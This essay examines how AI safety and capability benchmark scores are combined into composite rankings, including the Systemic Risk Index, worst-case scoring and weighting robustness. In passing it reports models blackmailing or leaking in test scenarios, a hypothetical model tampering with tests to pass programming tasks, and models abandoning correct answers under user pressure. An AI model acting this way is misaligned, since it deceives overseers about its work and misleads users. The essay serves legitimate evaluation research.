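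Capability also doesn't seem to make models safer in general. Wang, Han and colleagues compared models' knowledge scores with two kinds of behaviour. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40. The correlation with resisting jailbreaks was +0.08 among 21 models and +0.34 among 41. For blackmail and leaks, the correlation was +0.71 among five Anthropic models and −1.00 among four Mistral models. All these estimates are imprecise, but they don't support assuming that a capable model is safe. At about the same level of knowledge, o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

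Even with a valid safety score, the company can count a benefit twice if its capability weight already includes that benefit. Suppose the company gave capability half the weight partly because more capable models make fewer costly mistakes. If the safety score also covers those mistakes, the company should lower the capability weight to reflect only the value of the extra work the models do.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how much damage each failure does, which can be greater in a more capable model. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but does three times as much damage per failure, its safety score goes up even though the expected harm per request rises by 50%.

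## How much do published rankings and decisions depend on the aggregation?

If more capable models do more damage each time they fail, a safety score could account for this by falling as capability rises. The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard from EuroSafeAI, lets readers apply this adjustment and switch between a model's average and worst-case results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe building the index from 19 public benchmarks and using it to score 18 models.

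The index covers four risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. It has 1,188 test items. Each model is tested on every item as originally published, in four altered versions, and in a simulated workplace with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to comply. The altered versions change the wording, formality or framing, or add a request to reconsider the answer. The published version doesn't count towards the score, because models may have been trained on it.

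### Average and worst-case results

The average view is the mean of a model's score on the altered versions and its score on the workplace scenarios. The worst-case view takes the model's lowest score on each item and averages these scores. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Model | Altered versions | Scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 86.68 | 93.15 | 89.92 | 73.22 |
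| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 72.59 | 72.25 | 72.42 | 35.83 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 78.53 | 66.16 | 72.35 | 50.28 |
| **Qwen 3.7 Flash** | 80.30 | 64.32 | 72.31 | 49.28 |
| **Mistral Small 4** | 51.14 | 38.47 | 44.81 | 16.22 |

Llama 3.1 8B is 0.07 points ahead of Gemma 4 31B on average and 14.45 points behind in the worst case. It leads on average only because the scenarios get half the weight, as much as the four altered versions together. If the scenarios got less than about 49.4% of the weight, Gemma would lead. If the scenarios and the four versions each counted for a fifth, Gemma would lead by about 76.1 to 72.5. Sampling error with 1,188 items is roughly one point, so the published lead is no evidence that Llama is safer even on average.

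Two models can have the same average score but very different worst-case scores, because the worst-case score depends on how a model's failures are spread over the items. Suppose a test has 100 items with five versions each, and the worst-case score counts an item as safe only if the model answers all five versions safely. If one model fails every version of 20 items and another fails exactly one version of every item, both give safe answers 80% of the time, but the first has a worst-case score of 80 and the second has a worst-case score of 0.

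The average score is more relevant to people who ask a question once, while the worst-case score is more relevant to an attacker who can keep rephrasing a request until the model helps. But worst-case scores depend on how many versions of each item the testers write. If a model has an independent 90% chance of being safe on each version, it will be safe on every version of an item 59% of the time when there are five versions and 35% of the time when there are ten. Worst-case scores from tests with different numbers of versions are therefore not comparable.

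Errors in the test also affect the worst-case score more than the average. If a grader wrongly marked 2% of safe answers as unsafe, a perfectly safe model would lose two points from its average score and almost ten from its worst-case score with five versions. A rewrite that changes the meaning of a request can cause similar errors. When a human checked 96 rewritten items for Emmerson and colleagues, 83% still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did.

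Ranking the models by average score or by worst-case score gives almost the same order. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.99, and no model moves by more than two places. But the worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. If a buyer required a score of at least 70, 13 of the 18 models would pass on the average and only two in the worst case. A robust ranking is therefore little help for deciding whether any of the models is safe enough.

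### A score that falls as capability rises

To adjust for capability, the dashboard uses

score(w) = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a capability index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and w is a weight that the reader sets with a slider. This is a weighted geometric mean of safety and the distance between the model's capability and 100. When w is 0, only safety counts. When w is 1, the least capable model ranks first, however unsafe it is.

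The trade-off rate follows from the logarithm of the score, (1 − w) log s + w log(100 − c). A small rise in c lowers this by w/(100 − c) per point, and a small rise in s increases it by (1 − w)/s per point. One more point of capability therefore requires

(w/(1 − w)) × s/(100 − c)

more points of safety to keep the score the same. With w = 0.5, s = 80 and c = 50, the rate is 80/50, or 1.6 safety points. At a capability of 20 it would be 1, and at 90 it would be 8.

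The rate at which safety offsets capability is harder to defend when safety varies. At the same capability and weight, a model that scores 40 on safety needs 0.8 more points of safety to offset a point of capability, half as many as the model that scores 80. If expected harm were proportional to capability times the share of unsafe behaviour, the less safe model would need more extra safety, because each additional task it can do brings more failures. Keeping expected harm constant would take 0.4 points for the model that scores 80 and 1.2 for the one that scores 40.

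The formula also penalises a perfectly safe model for being capable. With w = 0.5, a model that scores 100 for safety gets 94.9 if its capability is 10 and 70.7 if its capability is 50. One defence is that safety tests miss some failures, which are likely to be worse in a more capable model. In that case, w reflects how much the reader distrusts the safety tests.

A model that hardly anyone would call safe can rank first when w is large. Suppose one model scores 88 for safety and 50 for capability, and another scores 36 for safety and 5 for capability. The second ranks higher when w is above about 0.58.

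This score measures risk, so a buyer who moves the slider to the right because she cares about capability will get the opposite of what she wants. For example, the help-desk company's original candidates were model A, which scored 90 for safety and 70 for capability, and model B, which scored 80 and 85. An ordinary geometric mean with equal weights ranks B first, by 82.5 to 79.4. The Systemic Risk Index formula with w = 0.5 ranks A first, by 52.0 to 34.6. Both formulas use the same scores and give capability the same nominal weight, but the first treats capability as a benefit and the second treats it as a danger.

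Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate their understanding. Twenty gave themselves high ratings for knowing whether higher scores were better, 14 for understanding the weights, and ten for understanding what the score does not represent. Because these are self-ratings, the number who actually understood each point may well be lower.

A new edition of the capability index can also change a model's safety rating without any change in the model. Suppose a harder edition lowers all capability scores by a sixth. With w = 0.5, a model that scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability would fall to 50 for capability, and its rating would rise from 56.6 to 63.2. A model with the same safety score and a capability of 30 would gain only 2.6 points. The gap between them would shrink because the formula uses 100 on the capability index as a fixed limit, even though the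 meaning of 100 depends on the tests chosen for the index. Publishers of such ratings should therefore state the edition of the index along with the weight.

### Scoring a company instead of a model

The Systemic Risk Index also scores companies by combining the results of their models. These scores match an unweighted mean of the four risks, so ten points on manipulation count as much as ten points on weapons of mass destruction. Someone who thinks a failure involving a biological weapon is usually far worse than one involving manipulation would want different weights.

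In the worst-case view, Anthropic has the highest score on all four risks and Mistral the lowest, so no choice of positive weights can change their positions. But the order of xAI and Z.ai, which score 59.6 and 59.3 overall, does depend on the weights. xAI does better on weapons and cyberattacks, while Z.ai does better on manipulation and loss of control. If loss of control counted for more than about 29% of the overall score and the other three risks shared the rest equally, Z.ai would move ahead.

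A company's score can hide differences between its models. In the worst case, Z.ai's GLM 5 scores 61.4 and its newer GLM 5.2 scores 58.0. xAI's Grok 4.3 also scores higher than Grok 4.5, 61.9 to 59.3. A buyer who wants the newest model needs that model's own result.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies on their wider safety practices and governance, as Emmerson and colleagues explain, rather than on model test results. A company with good procedures could still release a model that fails many tests, and one with poor procedures could release a cautious model. An investor or regulator might reasonably care more about the procedures, because they also affect models that the company hasn't built yet. But a company-level index can't help a buyer choose between two models from the same company. Averaging it with a model's test results would also give every model from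 that company the same bonus or penalty.

### Four tests of robustness

Other teams have tested how much their rankings change with a different formula or different weights. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 language models on their use of long inputs. Its composite is the harmonic mean of three category scores, one each for basic operations such as retrieval, practical tasks such as understanding code, and a general assessment. *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) took the harmonic mean of seven scores for 42 small models that process images and text.

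*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) has the composite closest to a combination of safety and competence. It is the harmonic mean of a score for moral judgement and a score for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The paper uses it to compare ten ways of prompting a model, and to compare four models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tests how well 37 language models can imitate real people answering a questionnaire. Its composite is a weighted sum of five components, including how closely the models' answers match the distribution of human answers and whether they show the same correlations.

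| Study | What changed | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|
| **Huang and colleagues** | Arithmetic or geometric mean instead of harmonic | At least 0.995 |
| **Huang and colleagues** | Lowest category score instead of harmonic mean | 0.945 or 0.988, depending on the input lengths |
| **Park and Kim** | Other means, the minimum, or changed weights | At least 0.94 |
| **Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė** | Equal weights | 0.99 |
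| **Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė** | Only two of the five components | 0.50 |

Thomas and colleagues found that replacing the harmonic mean with an arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of the ten prompting strategies by more than one place.

A rank correlation can be high even when individual models move many places, so most of these results may be less reassuring than they seem. With 42 models, moving one by ten places lowers the correlation by only about 0.009. A correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of about four places. Park and Kim found that some models' ranks differed by up to ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic means.

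Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how this happens. It scored only 0.078 on one of the seven scores in PRISM-VLM, which measures whether a model sticks to a correct answer through three rounds of pressure from the user. Its arithmetic mean is still 0.55, slightly above the 0.53 of InternVL3.5-2B, a much smaller model. On the harmonic mean, Haiku gets 0.31 and InternVL gets 0.47. For a buyer choosing between these two models, the choice of mean changes which one ranks higher, even though the correlation across all 42 models is high.

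The two results from the questionnaire study differ so much because one test changed the weights far more than the other. Equal weights moved each component's share by at most ten percentage points. The test that gave 0.50 removed three components that had made up 55% of the score, and few users of the original score would ignore those components entirely. Anyone who reports that a ranking is robust should therefore also say how far they moved the weights.

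### Why some rankings barely change

The effect of a change in weights depends largely on whether the criteria agree. Suppose an analyst measures safety and capability on scales with equal variance and compares two composites. One puts 80% of the weight on safety and 20% on capability, and the other does the reverse. If r is the correlation between safety and capability, the correlation between the two composites is

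(0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r).

The numerator is the covariance of the two composites, and the denominator is the variance of each. Both are expressed as multiples of the variance of one criterion. The next table also includes a smaller change, from 60/40 to 40/60.

| Correlation between the criteria | 80/20 against 20/80 | 60/40 against 40/60 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 0.96 | Above 0.99 |
| **0.5** | 0.79 | 0.97 |
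| **0** | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| **−0.5** | −0.04 | 0.79 |

These figures are correlations between the scores, and the correlation between the rankings is usually slightly lower. A drastic change in the weights hardly matters when the criteria agree closely, but it produces an almost unrelated ranking when they are moderately opposed.

Park and Kim's results fit this explanation. Resistance to pressure has an absolute correlation of at most 0.26 with each of their other six scores. Dropping it from the composite produced a ranking that correlated at 0.89 with the original, compared with 0.97 or more when they dropped any other score. The harmonic mean also gives resistance to pressure an effective weight of 0.26, nearly twice its nominal one-seventh, because some models score so low on it.

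The stability of a ranking depends on the spread of the scores as well as their correlation. Across the ten prompting strategies in ProMoral-Bench, the scores for moral judgement and refusals are almost uncorrelated, but the ranking is very stable. Moral judgement varies about 2.4 times as much as refusals, so it has more influence on an equally weighted mean. Two of the strategies also score only about 0.14 for moral judgement, which keeps them in the last two places on every kind of mean tested.

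The ranking of the four models is less stable than the ranking of strategies. Thomas and colleagues varied the weight on refusals from 20% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from second place to fourth. GPT-4.1 stayed first because it had the highest score on both criteria. Reporting only the ranking of strategies would mislead a reader who wanted to choose a model.

A stable ranking can even be a bad sign. If a leaderboard used a second capability test as its safety score, changing the weights would barely affect the ranking, but the ranking would measure almost nothing about safety. The safetywashing study found correlations with capability of 0.82 for ETHICS and −0.88 for the biology part of WMDP. If we treat these as ordinary correlations between scores of equal variance, the 80/20 and 20/80 composites have a correlation of 0.93 when ETHICS is the safety score and −0.70 when the biology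 part of WMDP is. Readers therefore need to interpret a robustness check together with the correlation between the criteria.

Rankings are also likely to be less stable among the models on a buyer's shortlist than in the whole field. Two tests may have a correlation of 0.9 across all models mainly because newer models do better on both. Suppose the variance from this shared factor is only a tenth as large among the shortlisted models, and all other variance is unchanged. The correlation between the tests then falls to 0.47, and the correlation between the 80/20 and 20/80 composites falls from 0.96 to 0.77. The buyer can find out how much the weights matter for her decision by repeating the check with only the models she is considering.

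### Choices made before the averaging

The definition of the criteria can matter more than the choice of mean. Park and Kim noticed that many models gave up a correct answer as soon as a user asked them to reconsider, before the user had suggested a false one. They tried a narrower measure that counts only cases where a model adopts the user's false answer. On this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.78 instead of 0.08, which would raise its composite from 0.31 to 0.61. The new ranking of all 42 models had a correlation of 0.88 with the original, lower than the rankings produced by any of the alternative means.

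The original measure suits someone who wants a model to stand by correct answers, and the narrower one suits someone worried about flattery. The narrower measure can miss flattery, though, because the test stops when a model first changes its answer. A model that always gives in at the first question never reaches the false suggestion, so it can't be recorded as adopting it.

The range of input lengths in a test can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues first scored models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When they extended the range to a million, 20 of the 26 models changed places, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth. Switching from a harmonic to an arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. The right range depends on how a company plans to use the model. A company that only needs to summarise short reports has no reason to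 care about performance at a million tokens.

Testers also have to decide how to count cheating. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 long programming tasks honestly, passes 20 by tampering with the tests, and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 60% if testers count cheating as success, 40% if they count it as failure, and 50% if they leave those 20 tasks out. The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate would therefore be longer than these tasks, shorter than them or equal to them, depending only on how testers treat the cheating.

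Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who doesn't get working software from a model that tampered with the tests. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Counting cheating as success may suit someone who wants to know what the model can achieve by any means. If a safety score includes cheating too, cheating can raise the capability score and lower the safety score, so its effect on the composite also depends on the weights.

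### Reporting a range of ranks

A more useful report shows how each option's rank varies under reasonable alternative methods. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) do this in *Global Index on Responsible AI* for 135 countries, which they score on AI policy, civil society involvement, and conditions such as the rule of law. In an uncertainty analysis, they calculated the ranking in 47 ways, using different normalisation methods, weights, and formulas. They then used sensitivity analysis to find out which choices had caused the changes in rank.

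Norway ranks first, and its published range includes no other rank. China ranks 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranks 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. These ranges are far more informative than one correlation for the whole list because they show which countries' positions are unreliable.

But even these ranges are too narrow, because they cover only 15 arithmetic methods and drop each country's highest and lowest rank. They leave out the geometric averages, which produced the biggest changes, especially with equal weights. Adeleke and colleagues argue that many countries score zero on some indicators because AI policy is so new, and that strong scores elsewhere should be able to compensate. That is a reasonable case for using an arithmetic average, but the ranges should still include the geometric results, since a reader who rejects the argument would want to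 see them.

Their geometric average also penalises low scores less than the usual one. To avoid multiplying by zero, they add 50 to each score before averaging and subtract 50 from the result. With equal weights, scores of 0 and 80 then give 30.6, compared with 40 for the arithmetic mean and 0 for the ordinary geometric mean. The choice of 50 is a judgement about how much a strong score should make up for a zero, so the sensitivity analysis should vary it too.

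### Who leads, and what a mistake would cost

For composites with two criteria, a publisher can report the exact range of weights under which each model leads. The four models in ProMoral-Bench have these scores:

| Model | Moral judgement | Refusals | Weight on refusals that puts it second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.800 | 0.710 | None, because it is always first |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.722 | 0.596 | Below 46% |
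| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 0.688 | 0.626 | 46% to 83% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.621 | 0.639 | Above 83% |

The last column comes from setting the harmonic means of two models equal and solving for the weight. A buyer who wants GPT-4.1 doesn't need to settle on a weight. If she can't use it, she only needs to decide whether refusals should count for less than 46%, between 46% and 83%, or more than 83%. The boundaries also depend on the team's choice to normalise the results against the best and worst in its own study. They are uncertain too, because with equal weights the team found no statistically significant differences between the other three models.

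A model can lead over a wide range of weights by a negligible amount, so the width of the range doesn't show how much score would be lost by choosing the wrong model. For the help-desk company, model A's lead over model B on a weighted mean is 25w − 15, where w is now the weight on safety. Suppose the company is sure only that w should be between 0.5 and 0.8. If it buys A and the right weight is 0.5, it loses 2.5 points. If it buys B and the right weight is 0.8, it loses 5 points. A company that wants to limit its largest possible loss should therefore buy A.

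The meaning of a composite point changes with the weights, so the company should also express these losses in points of a single criterion. Choosing A could lose the company the equivalent of 5 points of safety, and choosing B could lose it 6.25. In points of capability, the losses are 5 and 25. A is the more cautious purchase in either unit, but its advantage is much larger in points of capability.

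The same calculation works for a choice between two views of the evidence, here the average and the worst case. A buyer who picks Gemma 4 31B over Llama 3.1 8B gives up 0.07 points if the average matters, and one who picks Llama gives up 14.45 points if the worst case matters. If she values points equally in both views, she should pick Llama only if she is more than 99.5% sure that the average is the right one.

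Losses like these matter more to a decision than rank correlations, but researchers know little about how composites affect real decisions. None of the four robustness studies follows a purchase, a law or a release that relied on its score. Park and Kim acknowledge that they haven't shown whether their score predicts success at real tasks, people's preferences or the number of incidents. According to Emmerson and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate the models and reduce those risks, but doesn't specify which technical tests provide good evidence. They say their dashboard is meant for inspecting evidence, not for certifying a model or company as safe.

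A buyer or regulator who relies on a composite could help fill this gap by recording the weights, the version of each test and the runner-up before deciding. If incidents later prove more common or costly than expected, she can then check whether a different weight would have changed her choice, or whether the safety score was wrong.
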